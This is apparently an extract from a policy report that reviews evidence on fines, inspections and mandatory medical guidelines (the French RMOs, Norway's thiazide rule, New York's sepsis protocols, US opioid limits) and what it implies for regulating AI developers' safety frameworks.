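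*The democracy effect* (Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei, 2024) presents a simpler way to estimate the effect of voting. The abstract of the working-paper version reports that the effect appeared again in the 2010 data but not in a new experiment where participants did real work and their pay did not depend on how hard others worked. Voting may therefore help mainly where each person wants to comply only if others do.

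AI developers are partly in that position, since a company might be willing to delay a dangerous model if its rivals did the same but not if they would overtake it. With a modest fine, companies might then comply more with a rule they had agreed on together than with the same rule imposed by a legislature. But a framework that one company writes for itself gives no assurance about what rivals will do, and the company's choice to adopt it gives them no reason to hold back. A company can also weaken its own framework later, whereas participants in these experiments could not weaken the rule after voting for it.

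Legal penalties can also make people police each other less. *The Interaction of Legal and Social Norm Enforcement* (2010) describes an experiment in which participants could punish one another for contributing too little to a common fund. When there was also a mild legal penalty, they punished each other less, but total compliance still rose and enforcement cost less. Legal penalties for AI companies might similarly lead engineers who would once have objected to a skipped test to leave the matter to the regulator.

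### Inspections and warnings

In the Haifa centres and the St. Gallen laboratory, breaking the rule almost always led to the fine. Regulators usually have to find a violation before they can impose a fine, so it also matters whether more inspections improve conduct.

David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson studied inspections by California's workplace safety agency, which selected some firms in hazardous industries at random. Injuries fell at the inspected firms compared with similar eligible firms that the agency did not choose, and the researchers found no sign of lost jobs. Inspectors could both fine a firm and order it to fix a hazard, such as an unguarded machine, so the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from fear of fines and how much from having hazards pointed out.

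Esther Duflo and colleagues found a weaker effect when they worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The regulator greatly increased inspections at randomly chosen industrial plants, but compliance with pollution limits improved only slightly. The researchers argue that the regulator already had a fair idea of which plants were worst and was sending inspectors to them. Inspectors found fewer extreme polluters on the extra, randomly assigned visits. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme cases, so plants slightly over the limit faced little risk of a serious penalty from an extra visit.

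Differences in incentives probably widened the gap between the two results. An employer benefits from preventing injuries, because injured workers miss shifts and insurance premiums can rise. A factory owner who reduces smoke pays for equipment that mostly benefits the neighbours. An inspection that only reveals a problem may therefore be enough to make the employer fix it, while the factory owner needs to expect a penalty.

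Adam Sacarny and colleagues tested whether letters, without fines, would change how American doctors prescribe. They worked with Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, to write to doctors who prescribed far more of certain drugs than their peers did. In an early trial, on addictive painkillers and other controlled drugs, they detected no effect. In a later trial, they sent several letters to heavy prescribers of quetiapine, an antipsychotic that doctors often give to older patients for unapproved uses. The letters said how far the doctors exceeded their peers and that Medicare was reviewing their prescribing. These doctors then prescribed less quetiapine, and the reduction lasted.

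A warning can change professional conduct without a fine, although it does not always do so. The quetiapine letters combined persuasion with an implied threat, because a doctor who read that her insurer was reviewing her might imagine an audit or worse. Like the Haifa parents before the fine, she did not know what would happen if she continued as before. Medicare could also measure the letters' effect from its own prescription records, without asking the doctors.

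### From parents and students to AI companies

None of these experiments involved a large technology company, and the most famous one tested a deliberately tiny fine. Ten shekels was about 0.18% of the average monthly salary in Israel. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be the same share of monthly revenue for a company with about $6.7 billion in annual revenue. The comparison is rough because revenue is not the same as a salary, but it suggests that a very large developer could see the cap as a price.

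A company's lawyers would also know the cap on the day the law took effect, while the parents in Haifa took weeks to learn that nothing worse than the fine would follow. If the lawyers concluded that the company could lose at most $1 million, the law might reassure the company more than it worried it. But a developer faces other risks besides the fine under SB 53. The attorney general's suit against OpenAI relies on other laws, and a developer cannot know in advance what a judge will order under them. In this respect, a developer is more like the parents in Asnières, who could still imagine their child being sent away, than the parents in Haifa.

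Fines are probably less likely to crowd out purely moral motives in large firms than in parents, but a firm's employees can still lose such a motive. A safety engineer who runs a test because she thinks it matters may do it less carefully once her manager describes it as a way to avoid a fine. None of the experiments reviewed here measured this effect. Tyran and Feld, like Dal Bó and colleagues, avoided moral language and never called the penalty a fine, so their laboratory studies could not have measured it even with engineers as participants. Calling an act a violation in a statute might strengthen people's sense of duty in a way that a neutral deduction of points does not.

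The inspection experiments come closest to the AI case because they involved real businesses and regulators. However, they depended on measurements that do not yet exist for AI. Injuries lead to insurance claims and smokestack emissions can be measured, but outsiders have no comparable record of how carefully a company tested a model. Inspecting an AI developer more often would achieve little if inspectors could see only the documents the company chose to show them. The targeting problem in Gujarat should matter less for AI because there are few enough large developers for a regulator to inspect them all, though it would still have to be willing to punish moderate violations.

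Experiments like these are hard to run on whole companies because there are so few developers. With six developers, three in each group, one unusual company could decide the result. A regulator could instead audit a random selection of promises from each company's framework, then check later whether the company kept those promises better than the others. The threat of an audit would affect the company's conduct only if the company knew about it in advance, but the company might then move staff from the other promises to the audited ones. The audits would look effective even if the company had done no more safety work in total, so the regulator would also need to measure the total amount of safety work.

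## France's fines for doctors who ignored guidelines

In October 1993, French health insurers and representatives of doctors in private practice signed an agreement that let the insurers fine doctors for departing from certain guidelines. These guidelines were called *références médicales opposables* (RMOs), which roughly means medical standards that an insurer can enforce against a doctor.

Several earlier plans to reduce health insurance spending had failed, according to *Les références médicales opposables sur le médicament* (Le Pape and Sermet, 1998). The authorities turned instead to "medically based" cost control, which meant saving money by discouraging useless care. The RMOs were also officially meant to improve the quality of care and end dangerous practices, but their legal basis emphasised controlling spending. A law of January 1993 had already called for national medical standards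 that would help to meet targets for medical spending, according to *Les recommandations des autorités sanitaires* (Mascret, 2015).

### Rules written as prohibitions

*The Introduction of Regulatory Practice Guidelines in the French Healthcare System* (Durieux, Chaix-Couturier and colleagues, 2000) describes the RMOs as short, negative sentences that began "it is inappropriate to". Under one, it was inappropriate to use second- or third-generation cephalosporins, a costly group of antibiotics, for common ear, nose and throat infections. Under another, it was inappropriate, and potentially dangerous, to prescribe two anti-inflammatory drugs together. Some rules left room for judgement. For example, doctors were not to add an anti-inflammatory to an antibiotic for a throat infection unless the patient had significant inflammation or pain.

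Insurers and doctors' representatives chose the topics. A national agency for evaluating health care drafted the rules, with help from the medicines agency on drugs, and published fuller advice on good practice alongside them. The insurers and doctors' representatives then decided which rules to make binding. Even with this representation, an individual doctor could be fined under a rule she had never supported.

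The first RMOs took effect in March 1994. The authorities later added 97 rules to the 146 in force, as the trade publication Clinica reported in *French add further medical guidelines*. The new rules covered subjects including hip replacements and blood tests for cancer. Of the resulting 243 rules, 77 concerned only the prescribing of drugs.

Prime Minister Alain Juppé's government expanded the scheme in 1996. A report by the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, said that Juppé's plan would extend the RMOs and make increases in doctors' fees depend on meeting spending targets. The *Ordonnance n° 96-345 du 24 avril 1996* carried out part of the plan, and the government, in explaining it, described the RMOs as one of several tools for controlling costs. Doctors who suspected that the rules existed to save money could cite this explanation as support.

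### From a prescription to a fine

The insurers' medical inspectors needed only the prescription to detect some departures from the guidelines, such as two anti-inflammatory drugs for the same patient. To enforce the cephalosporin rule, they also needed the diagnosis, because the same antibiotic might be right for a more serious infection. France was still developing standard codes for illnesses and procedures in 1996, and Durieux and colleagues list the lack of a suitable information system among the scheme's main weaknesses.

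The agreement reserved fines for doctors who departed from the rules repeatedly. Insurers calculated the amount from a weighted combination of three indices: the harm the practice could do, its cost, and the number of violations. A doctor who often combined dangerous drugs would therefore pay more than one who ordered a few needless tests.

Very few doctors were fined. Le Pape and Sermet count about 65 sanctioned doctors between October 1994 and December 1996. Durieux and colleagues count 121 by the end of 1997, or 0.1% of French private doctors. Castel and Robelet (2009), in *Comment rationaliser sans standardiser la médecine ?*, also give 121 but date the fines to 1995 and 1996.

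At those odds, a doctor who saved 500 francs' worth of time by ignoring the rules would lose on average only if the fine exceeded 500,000 francs. This somewhat overstates the fine needed for deterrence, because inspectors were more likely to check a habitual offender than the average doctor. Doctors may also have overestimated the risk, particularly in the first year, when nobody knew how strict the insurers would be.

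### How the fines lost their legal basis

Insurers' power to fine came from their agreement with doctors, so overturning the agreement would also end the fines. On 3 July 1998, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, annulled the agreement after a challenge by a doctors' union from the Ain, a department in eastern France. Replacement rules repeated the duty to follow the guidelines (RMOs). Another doctors' union challenged these rules, and the court annulled part of them on 28 July 1999.

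Castel and Robelet write that the two rulings declared the fines illegal. Mascret attributes the scheme's collapse to the fact that the penalties came from a contract and fell into disuse once it was gone. On this account, the scheme failed legally because of how the authorities had set up the penalty, not because judges thought the medical advice was wrong.

No law abolished the RMOs. Parliament later allowed insurers and doctors' unions to negotiate a new charge on doctors who ignored medical standards, but by 2009 the two sides had not asked the national health authority to supply standards for it. They had instead agreed on payments for doctors who followed positive recommendations. Some agreements set regional targets for cancer screening.

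After the fines ended, doctors could still be penalized for ignoring guidelines if a complaint or lawsuit was brought against them. In a case that reached the Conseil d'État in 2005, a disciplinary body had sanctioned a doctor partly because he had not offered his patients the recommended smear test for cervical cancer every three years. He argued that the guideline was not binding. The court held that the disciplinary body could use it as evidence of established medical knowledge, which doctors have a duty to take into account. Civil courts had long reasoned in a similar way when patients sued.

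### What happened to prescribing

Le Pape and Sermet worked at CREDES, a French health economics research centre. They studied 18 RMOs on drugs, using a survey in which doctors reported their diagnoses and prescriptions between December 1991 and August 1996. For each rule, they measured how often doctors departed from it in the year before it took effect. They assumed that this rate would otherwise have stayed the same, and attributed any fall to the rule.

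In the first year of the 1994 rules, doctors made about 26% fewer departures from them than this method predicted. The reduction was 17% for the rules introduced in 1995. Results varied widely between drugs, and some of the largest changes came from rules against prescribing two similar drugs at once.

| Practice that the RMO discouraged | Share of relevant consultations before the rule | Share in 1996 |
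|---|---|---|
| Newer cephalosporins for ordinary nose, throat and chest infections | 7.7% | 4% |
| Two or more drugs for an enlarged prostate | 9% | 1.6% |
| Two or more drugs to improve blood flow in the legs | 19% | 8% |

Doctors were much slower to stop prescribing two benzodiazepines (a class of tranquilliser) together, and these departures from the guidelines fell by only 13% in the first year. The one clear reversal involved a rule against prescribing anti-ulcer drugs for chronic gastritis. Doctors had disputed the rule from the start, and the authorities later withdrew it.

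The method has a serious weakness because, unlike an interrupted time series, it does not account for an existing trend. Le Pape and Sermet also acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of the rules from those of other policies or of changes in the drug market. The timing gives their interpretation some support, however. Cephalosporin prescribing fell when its rule took effect in March 1994, and double prescribing for the prostate fell when the authorities announced the rule on it in January 1995, so one outside event could hardly explain both.

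Doctors might also have kept using cephalosporins and recorded infections as more serious than they were to justify the prescriptions. If this had been common, prescriptions of the drugs for other illnesses should have risen and total sales should have held steady. But pharmacy sales of these cephalosporins fell in the first year, so at least part of the improvement came from doctors prescribing less of them. Neither the prescribing study nor the sales figures measure whether patients became healthier.

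### Whether spending fell

Reviews disagree about whether the RMOs saved money. *A Systematic Review of Cost-Sharing Strategies Used within Publicly-Funded Drug Plans* (Barnieh, Clement and colleagues, 2014) reports that the guidelines led to a net reduction in drug spending, while Castel and Robelet write that the savings were small. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things.

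| What the figure covers | What happened |
|---|---|
| Drug classes targeted by the 1994 rules | Prescribing costs fell by 545 million francs in the first year |
| The same classes, allowing for substitutes | Costs fell by 264 to 311 million francs |
| All drug spending | Growth slowed from 6–7% a year to 2.1% in 1994, then returned to 6% in 1995 |

The first two rows differ because doctors often replaced a discouraged drug with another one, and the cost of the substitutes offset roughly half of the initial saving. Most of the remaining saving came from antibiotics, with a net saving of up to 232 million francs. In 1995 the old and new rules together saved a further 125 to 133 million francs, less than 0.2% of what doctors prescribed.

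The claim of a net reduction is therefore right for the targeted prescriptions and their substitutes, but not for France's total drug spending, which grew every year. Barnieh and colleagues support their claim with a 1997 article in the *British Medical Journal* and the paper by Durieux and colleagues, who themselves say that researchers had done few evaluations. Barnieh and colleagues also blame low compliance on the absence of sanctions, but insurers had rarely fined anyone even when they had the power to.

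Philippe Cavalié used pharmacy sales to study the same question, in work that Le Pape and Sermet summarise. Between 1994 and 1995, sales of drug classes that had an RMO fell by 2.5%, while sales of other reimbursed drugs rose by 3.9%. These percentages may be unreliable, because together they imply total growth of about 2%, well below the 6% that Le Pape and Sermet report for 1995. Sales of the two groups may also have been following different trends already, because the authorities did not choose the targeted drugs at random.

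Cavalié then looked at four drug classes in detail. Sales of anti-ulcer drugs and newer cephalosporins fell in the first year and later rose again, though in 1996 they were still below their 1993 level. Sales of prostate and cholesterol drugs grew more slowly for a year, then returned to their earlier growth rate. He concluded that the effect of the RMOs did not last, while Le Pape and Sermet concluded that it did.

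The prostate rule discouraged doctors from prescribing two drugs together, and they largely stopped doing so. Sales of prostate drugs still kept growing, because more men saw a doctor about the condition, doctors treated a larger share of them, and each treatment cost more. An insurer interested only in its drug bill would consider the rule a failure, even though it succeeded in reducing pointless double prescriptions.

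The slowdown of 1994 is harder to interpret. Le Pape and Sermet think the rules probably made doctors more cautious about whole classes of drugs, including uses that the RMOs allowed. This wider caution lasted no more than a year. An early fear of strict enforcement that later faded could explain this, but so could a temporary increase in attention to prescribing.

### Whether doctors knew the rules

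In *Despite financial penalties, French physicians' knowledge of regulatory practice guidelines is poor*, Durieux and colleagues (2000) asked 321 family doctors to tell real RMOs from invented ones. The doctors scored 50.5 out of 100, compared with an average of 50 expected from guessing.

The doctors did slightly better at recognising which topics had RMOs, with an average score of 55.8. No doctor identified all 24 correct answers. The average score was 62.2 for real rules and 43.2 for invented ones. If these scores are percentages of correct answers, the doctors accepted 62% of the real rules and 57% of the invented ones, which suggests that many accepted any plausible rule they saw.

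These results are hard to reconcile with the fall in discouraged prescriptions. The doctors scored lower on rules about treatment (47.8) than on rules about diagnosis (53.2), yet the changes found in the CREDES study were in treatment. Doctors may have absorbed the message about antibiotics from colleagues or the medical press without remembering that it was an RMO. They may also have learned the few rules that affected their daily work and ignored the rest. Or the changes that CREDES attributed to the rules might have happened anyway. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it tested recognition of the rules and did not record what each doctor prescribed.

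### What the fines did to the reputation of guidelines

Many French doctors first encountered clinical guidelines through the RMOs. The sociologists Castel and Robelet report that doctors at first associated guidelines only with the RMOs, which they saw as prohibitions with fines attached. The national agency was trying to present its guidelines as help with everyday decisions, but because it also worked on the RMOs, doctors saw it as the "armed wing" of the health insurers.

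Prohibitions leave doctors more choice than positive instructions do, since a doctor who is told not to treat an infection with one drug can still choose among the others. Castel and Robelet accordingly note that the RMOs could be seen as a compromise that protected doctors' autonomy. But a list of punishable mistakes gives a doctor little help in deciding what to do, and when it is part of a plan to cut spending, she has reason to read it as a set of limits on her work.

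Doctors had better grounds for suspicion of some rules than of others. Le Pape and Sermet distinguish rules against dangerous practices, such as combining two anti-inflammatories, from rules that limited care with small benefits, such as extra ultrasound scans in a normal pregnancy. An extra scan may do some good, so medical evidence alone cannot show that it is inappropriate. Someone has to decide how much the public should pay for a small benefit, and a doctor may reasonably object when that decision is presented as medical advice.

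The agency spent years trying to regain doctors' trust. It added more practising clinicians to the groups that wrote guidelines and tried to include rival schools of thought. It called its texts "recommendations" and avoided the word "references", which would have reminded doctors of the RMOs. It also favoured phrases such as "adapt" and "reassess periodically", which let doctors decide what the guideline requires. Castel and Robelet attribute this partly to gaps in the scientific evidence, but mainly to the wish to make guidelines acceptable.

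With the vaguer wording, neither an inspector nor a researcher can easily tell whether a doctor has "adapted" a treatment properly. The change resembles dilution, except that the guideline writers were trying to win doctors over, not to escape a penalty themselves. The damage to the reputation of guidelines did not last, and by 2009 few French doctors rejected them in principle.

### Why the savings were so small

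The best explanation for the small effect on total drug spending is that the rules studied covered few prescriptions. The prescriptions they discouraged made up only 2.6% of the value of all drug prescribing in 1993. If doctors had stopped writing them all and prescribed nothing instead, drug spending would have fallen by 2.6%, less than half of a normal year's growth at the time. Doctors gave up only about a quarter of these prescriptions, and often prescribed something else instead. Stricter enforcement of the same rules could not have changed total spending much.

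Most of the discouraged prescriptions continued, and scope does not explain why. Part of the reason was probably that doctors who knew the real odds of a fine had little to fear. But for most of the 1994 rules, departures stayed at their new level or fell further in the second year. If doctors had complied only because they feared detection, they should have returned to their old prescribing as they learned how rarely insurers fined anyone, much as parents in Haifa came late more often once they understood the penalty.

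Le Pape and Sermet draw the opposite lesson, that the possibility of a fine made the advice more effective even though insurers seldom imposed one. They cite a review by Pierre Durieux, who found that most efforts to inform or train doctors have little effect and that any effect fades. The RMOs combined printed information with a threat, and their effect lasted. This suggests that the threat helped but doesn't prove it, because no group of French doctors received the same rules without the threat. The rules may simply have been easier to follow than most medical advice, since leaving a second drug off a prescription takes less effort than learning a new treatment.

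Doctors' ignorance of the rules may also explain the remaining departures, especially after the list grew to 243 rules. It would have weakened the effect of inspections too, since a doctor who does not know she is breaking a rule cannot respond to a higher risk of being caught. Hiring more inspectors might then have produced more fines without improving prescribing much. A shorter list of rules that doctors encountered every week would have been easier to remember and cheaper to enforce.

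There is less evidence that doctors complied less because they rejected the scheme's purpose. They complied substantially with the antibiotic rules, which had strong scientific support, even though those rules also produced most of the savings. Compliance collapsed on the gastritis rule, whose content they disputed. This suggests that doctors would follow a rule they considered medically sound even when they distrusted the motives behind it. However, this inference relies on only one disputed rule, and the slow change in benzodiazepine prescribing shows that a habit can persist for other reasons, perhaps because patients already taking two tranquillisers are reluctant to give one up.

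## Other medical guidelines that were made mandatory

Norway introduced a rule in 2004 that doctors starting a patient on treatment for uncomplicated high blood pressure should try a thiazide first. This was much simpler than the French system, which expected doctors to keep track of as many as 243 prohibitions. Thiazides are cheap, long-established drugs that help the body get rid of salt and water. Many of the alternatives cost about ten times as much and work about equally well, according to *The Effects of Mandatory Prescribing of Thiazides for Newly Treated, Uncomplicated Hypertension* (Fretheim, Håvelsrud and colleagues, 2007).

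### Norway's rule on blood pressure drugs

The Norwegian parliament passed the rule in late 2003, and it took effect on 1 March 2004. The national insurance scheme would pay for a first drug other than the recommended one only if the doctor wrote a medical reason in the patient's record. Nobody had to approve the reason in advance. A doctor who ignored the rule could in theory lose the right to write prescriptions that the scheme paid for, but no doctor had ever received this penalty, and the authorities did very little monitoring in the first year.

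Fretheim and colleagues ran an interrupted time series analysis on the electronic records of 61 general practices in and around Oslo, with 11 monthly measurements on each side of a three-month transition period. Before the transition, about 10% of patients starting treatment got a thiazide, and the trend was roughly flat. Afterwards the share was about 25% and stayed there. Patients did no worse after the transition, when the share who reached their blood pressure target within four months went from 56.6% to 58.4% and the share who needed a second drug went from 24.0% to 21.8%. Both differences were small enough to be chance.

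Most of the increase came during the transition, before the rule was in force. By then doctors had read about it in the medicines agency's bulletin and in a lively newspaper debate. Simple deterrence cannot easily explain a change that began before the insurer could refuse a claim and continued when almost nobody was checking. Doctors may have accepted the rule as legitimate, or they may have wanted to spare patients a drug bill the scheme might not cover. The study has no control group, so it cannot rule out that the debate alone changed some doctors' minds.

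The rule changed prescribing more than persuasion usually does. A review that Fretheim and colleagues cite found that education, reminders, feedback and financial incentives typically shifted the prescribing of blood pressure drugs by 3 percentage points. Their own earlier trial in Norwegian practices combined educational visits, feedback and computer reminders, and raised thiazide prescribing by 10 points. *Rational Prescribing in Primary Care (RaPP)* reports that drug savings during that trial did not cover its cost, but that the programme would probably have paid for itself if the effect had lasted a second year. The rule shifted prescribing by 15 points with little monitoring and negligible penalties, and Fretheim and colleagues considered it far more cost-effective.

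The comparison makes the rule look somewhat more effective than it was. The trial's control group removed the influence of any national news, while the 15 points include any effect of the newspaper debate. The rule also came after years of argument in favour of thiazides, and about a third of the practices studied had already received the trial's visits and reminders.

Savings fell far short of their estimated potential. *International variation in prescribing antihypertensive drugs* used figures for 2000 to estimate that cheaper prescribing could save Norway $5.38 per inhabitant a year. Fretheim and colleagues estimated the actual saving in the first year at $0.16. The rule covered only patients who were starting treatment, and three-quarters of them still got a drug other than a thiazide. Prices of rival drugs also fell, and without the price changes the saving would have been about twice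 as large. The researchers expected a saving of only $1.21 per inhabitant even after five years.

Medical reasons could not plausibly explain so many exceptions. Fretheim and colleagues suggest that drug company marketing and real disagreement about thiazides contributed. Nineteen consultants and professors at an Oslo university hospital wrote to the health minister in protest, though the Norwegian Medical Association did not oppose the rule. Tighter control over exceptions might have raised compliance, but it would have cost more to run and provoked more resistance.

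*Choice of generic antihypertensive drugs for the primary prevention of cardiovascular disease* (Wisløff, Selmer and colleagues, 2012) compared the drugs at generic prices and found that a calcium-channel blocker was the best first choice. On that analysis, a doctor who still followed the 2004 rule would by then have been prescribing the wrong drug first.

Ntais, Talias and colleagues (2024), in *Managing Pharmaceutical Costs in Health Systems*, claim that prescribing guidelines are worthless unless someone rewards doctors who follow them and punishes those who flagrantly don't. Norway is a counterexample to the strong form of this claim, because nobody had ever used its only sanction. Belgium fits the claim better. Barnieh and colleagues describe a quota there that required at least 27% of a doctor's prescriptions in 2008 to be for lower-priced drugs. Doctors who missed it faced six more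 months of monitoring and then, if they didn't improve, a fine of €1,000 to €5,000. Barnieh and colleagues credit the scheme with doubling the prescribing of cheap drugs between 2004 and 2005, but a comparison of two years cannot show the earlier trend. The quota applied to a doctor's prescriptions as a whole, so doctors could still choose the expensive drug for any particular patient.

### New York's hospitals and their own protocols

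Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs, and patients need antibiotics and fluids quickly. After a 12-year-old boy, Rory Staunton, died of it in April 2012, New York became the first American state to require hospitals to have a plan for treating it. The text of the regulations, from the New York State Department of Health (2018), left each hospital to write the plan, within limits:

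- The hospital's doctors wrote a protocol that covered screening, time limits for antibiotics, treatment goals, and which patients to exclude, such as those who had chosen palliative care.
- The hospital sent it to the state by 1 July 2013 and had to put it into practice within 45 days of a letter confirming that it met the criteria.
- The hospital trained its staff and updated the protocol as evidence changed.
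- It reported how often it followed "its own sepsis protocols", along with data from which the state could calculate death rates, and the state could audit the figures.

This is the closest medical parallel to an AI developer bound by its own safety framework under SB 53. Unlike California, New York reviewed the text before it took effect. New York also collected data on patient deaths, a measure that hospitals could not redefine. A hospital that gave itself generous time limits could report excellent compliance, but this would not lower the death rate the state saw.

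The health department wrote that the regulation "creates no new penalty or sanction". The pressure came from publicity instead. *In-Hospital vs 30-Day Sepsis Mortality at US Safety-Net and Non–Safety-Net Hospitals* describes how the state publicly identifies hospitals whose death rates are higher or lower than expected. Hospital associations supported the rules, and several had already started their own sepsis programmes. Clinicians had a say in the rules from early on, and people involved in drafting them later said officials had won doctors' respect by admitting the science was unsettled.

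Compliance rose, though not to high levels. According to figures cited in *Decoding Sepsis*, the share of patients at 183 New York hospitals who received every element of the three-hour treatment package rose from 53.4% to 64.7% over 27 months. Mortality fell from 28.8% to 24.4% over the same period, but sepsis deaths were also falling elsewhere.

Kahn, Davis and colleagues therefore compared New York with Florida, Maryland, Massachusetts and New Jersey, which had no such rules at the time (*Association Between State-Mandated Protocolized Sepsis Care and In-hospital Mortality Among Adults*, 2019). They used records of about a million admissions to 509 hospitals between January 2011 and September 2015, and published their analysis plan before receiving the final data. The table shows the unadjusted share of sepsis patients who died in hospital within 30 days.

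| | Before the rules | After the rules | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 26.3% | 22.0% | −4.3 points |
| Four other states | 22.0% | 19.1% | −2.9 points |

On these raw figures, New York improved by 1.4 points more than the other states. In their main analysis, Kahn and colleagues estimate that by the tenth quarter after the rules began, New York's mortality was 3.2 points lower than expected relative to the other states (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 5.4). Their estimates for all ten quarters average 2.2 points.

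The estimate exceeds the raw difference largely because mortality had been falling more slowly in New York than in the other states before 2013. In calculating expected mortality, the researchers assumed that this gap in trends would have continued without the rules, so the estimated effect includes both closing the gap and then improving faster than the other states. When they compared New York only with states that had similar earlier trends, the estimates were slightly smaller and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

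The timing of the fall also weakens the evidence for the protocols, even though the results were similar in two further analyses. The first estimated drop, of 2.0 points, came between April and June 2013, before hospitals had to submit their protocols. Because hospitals may have prepared early, Kahn and colleagues moved the end of the baseline period back by six months in one analysis. In the other, they excluded the New York City hospitals that had joined an earlier sepsis campaign.

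Death rates can also fall without any change in treatment. If hospitals label milder infections as sepsis, the average sepsis patient is less ill and mortality drops. Kahn and colleagues found no sign that the rules changed how hospitals coded sepsis. Their patient counts support this, since sepsis admissions per quarter grew by about 21% in New York and 24% in the other states. A hospital could also lower its death rate by moving dying patients elsewhere, but the share of New York's patients discharged to nursing homes and similar facilities barely changed.

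Kahn and colleagues say the mechanism is unknown, but suggest a mixture of faster antibiotics and fluids, staff training, and a change in hospital culture. They warn that the rules may mainly have corrected poor care in a state that started with high mortality. In an editor's note printed with the study, Demetrios Kyriacou added that the state had introduced all the required steps together, so some might be useless and divert staff from the useful ones.

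*Sepsis Protocols*, by End Sepsis, the advocacy group founded by the boy's family, repeats the health department's statement that the protocols saved 16,000 lives in five years. At the rate of admissions in Kahn and colleagues' data, that would mean the protocols cut mortality by about 4.3 percentage points, as much as the entire raw fall in New York. Since mortality also fell by 2.9 points in states without the rules, the 16,000 probably includes many patients who would have survived anyway.

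In late 2015 the federal Medicare programme began to require hospitals to report how often they gave a standard sepsis treatment package, known as SEP-1. *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management* followed 117,510 patients at 114 hospitals over four years. Hospitals immediately ordered more blood tests for lactate, one of the items in the package, but the existing trend in antibiotic use did not change, nor did the share of patients who died or went to a hospice. Medicare measured compliance without requiring hospitals to have a protocol or train staff, which may be why testing increased but deaths did not fall.

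Medicare decided in 2023 to tie payment to compliance with the SEP-1 sepsis bundle as well, CIDRAP's *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle* reported. A later study of 590 patients found lower mortality among those whose care complied. But the other patients were older and sicker, and the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for this, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Another study questions SEP-1 bundle*. A hospital could therefore lose money for departing from a bundle that may not have helped the patient.

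### Harm from complying too much

A rule can also do harm when doctors follow it too eagerly. Kyriacou gives the example of pneumonia, where studies had linked early antibiotics to better survival. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, therefore set a standard that emergency departments should give pneumonia patients antibiotics within four hours, and compliance affected hospitals' earnings. Doctors who wait for a firm diagnosis can miss such a deadline. Later research found that more patients were being misdiagnosed with pneumonia and given antibiotics they did not need, and the commission then revised the rule.

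The American opioid guideline of 2016 did more damage. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) wrote it as voluntary advice for primary care doctors who treat adults with chronic pain, and excluded cancer treatment and end-of-life care. It advised doctors to avoid raising the daily dose to the equivalent of 90 milligrams of morphine or more, or to "carefully justify" doing so. For short-term pain, it advised that three days' supply was often enough and that patients would rarely need more than seven.

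Other bodies turned the guideline's numbers into mandatory limits. Many states capped the length of first prescriptions, often at seven days, though some had begun before the guideline appeared. Insurers and pharmacy chains programmed their computers to block prescriptions above a set dose or duration, and Medicare's drug plans introduced similar checks in 2019. Doctors who departed from the advice now faced the penalty of a refused prescription, and some feared an investigation by the licensing board. Pharmacy computers could check the dose but not the doctor's justification for it, so they often blocked prescriptions that the guideline would have allowed as exceptions.

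In an interrupted time series published in 2018, Amy Bohnert and colleagues found that the monthly rate of high-dose opioid prescriptions was falling by 3.6 per 100,000 people each month before the 2016 guideline and by 8.0 each month afterwards. The data end in 2017, before the pharmacy and Medicare limits of 2018 and 2019, so those limits cannot have caused the faster decline. The guideline may have caused much of it while it was still only advice, but the study had no comparison group, and doctors were also hearing about the overdose crisis from many other sources.

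A 2021 study by Alicia Agnoli and colleagues covered 113,618 Americans who had been on stable, fairly high doses of long-term opioids. After a dose reduction, there were 9.3 overdoses and withdrawal crises per 100 patients a year, compared with 5.5 among patients whose dose stayed the same. For mental health crises, the rates were 7.6 and 3.3. Doctors may have cut doses because a patient was already in trouble, which would exaggerate the harm. The study also did not record why each doctor reduced the dose, so we cannot tell from it how many of the crises resulted from the limits.

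Deborah Dowell, Tamara Haegerich and Roger Chou, who wrote the guideline, objected in *No Shortcuts to Safer Opioid Prescribing* (2019) to policies that cited it in support of hard dose limits and abrupt reductions. The guideline had told doctors to be careful about raising doses but did not recommend a hard limit, and it did not support suddenly cutting the dose of a patient who had taken opioids for years.

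Penalizing only one kind of mistake gives cautious doctors a reason to make the other kind. A doctor who kept a patient on 120 milligrams risked refused prescriptions and awkward questions. Cutting the dose to 80 avoided both, even if the patient ended up in an emergency department.

In its revised 2022 opioid guideline, the CDC removed dose and duration figures from the formal recommendations but still discussed doses in the supporting text. It also warned against treating its advice as an inflexible standard or using it to justify abrupt dose reductions. The CDC had good reason to remove the figures, because a legislature or insurer can easily copy a number into a rule without the explanation around it.

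### A payment penalty that never began

Congress tried to reduce unnecessary scans through the Protecting Access to Medicare Act of 2014. Before ordering an expensive scan such as an MRI for a Medicare outpatient, a doctor would have to consult software containing criteria for when the scan was appropriate, but would not have to follow its advice. The radiologist who performed the scan would have to state on the bill that the doctor had consulted the software, or Medicare would not pay. The Act also provided that doctors who departed from the criteria most often would later need prior approval for scans.

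The law set a start date of January 2017. Medicare postponed it, began a testing period without penalties in 2020, and then postponed the penalties again. In its payment rules for 2024, Medicare suspended the programme and withdrew the regulations.

The main obstacle was detecting violations. The radiologist submitted the bill, but a different doctor in a different office had to consult the guidelines. The law also exempted emergencies and some other cases, and Medicare's payment system could not reliably identify which bills needed the statement. Strict enforcement would have meant refusing payment for legitimate scans. It would also have penalized the wrong person, since the radiologist would lose the fee when the other doctor failed to consult the guidelines.

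The criteria also had gaps. Medicare had tested such software between 2011 and 2013, and Peter Hussey and colleagues at the research organisation RAND found that the software had no relevant criterion for about two-thirds of the scans doctors ordered. The case shows that a legislature can enact a penalty that no one is able to apply. Because the penalties never took effect, it provides no evidence on whether refusing payment would have reduced unnecessary scans.

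### Features of the rules that worked

Norway and New York had better results than the other two cases, though both results come with caveats. The table compares the four cases on features that might explain the difference.

| Case | What the rule asked | Detecting a departure | Room for exceptions | Clinical agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, thiazides | One drug first | Easy from records, but few checks | A note in the patient's record | Divided |
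| New York, sepsis | Follow the hospital's own reviewed protocol | Hospital reports, open to audit | Protocols named patients to exclude | Broad on early treatment, less so on mandates |
| US opioid limits | Stay under a dose or number of days | Automatic at the pharmacy | Often slow or missing in practice | Broad on caution, weak on fixed limits |
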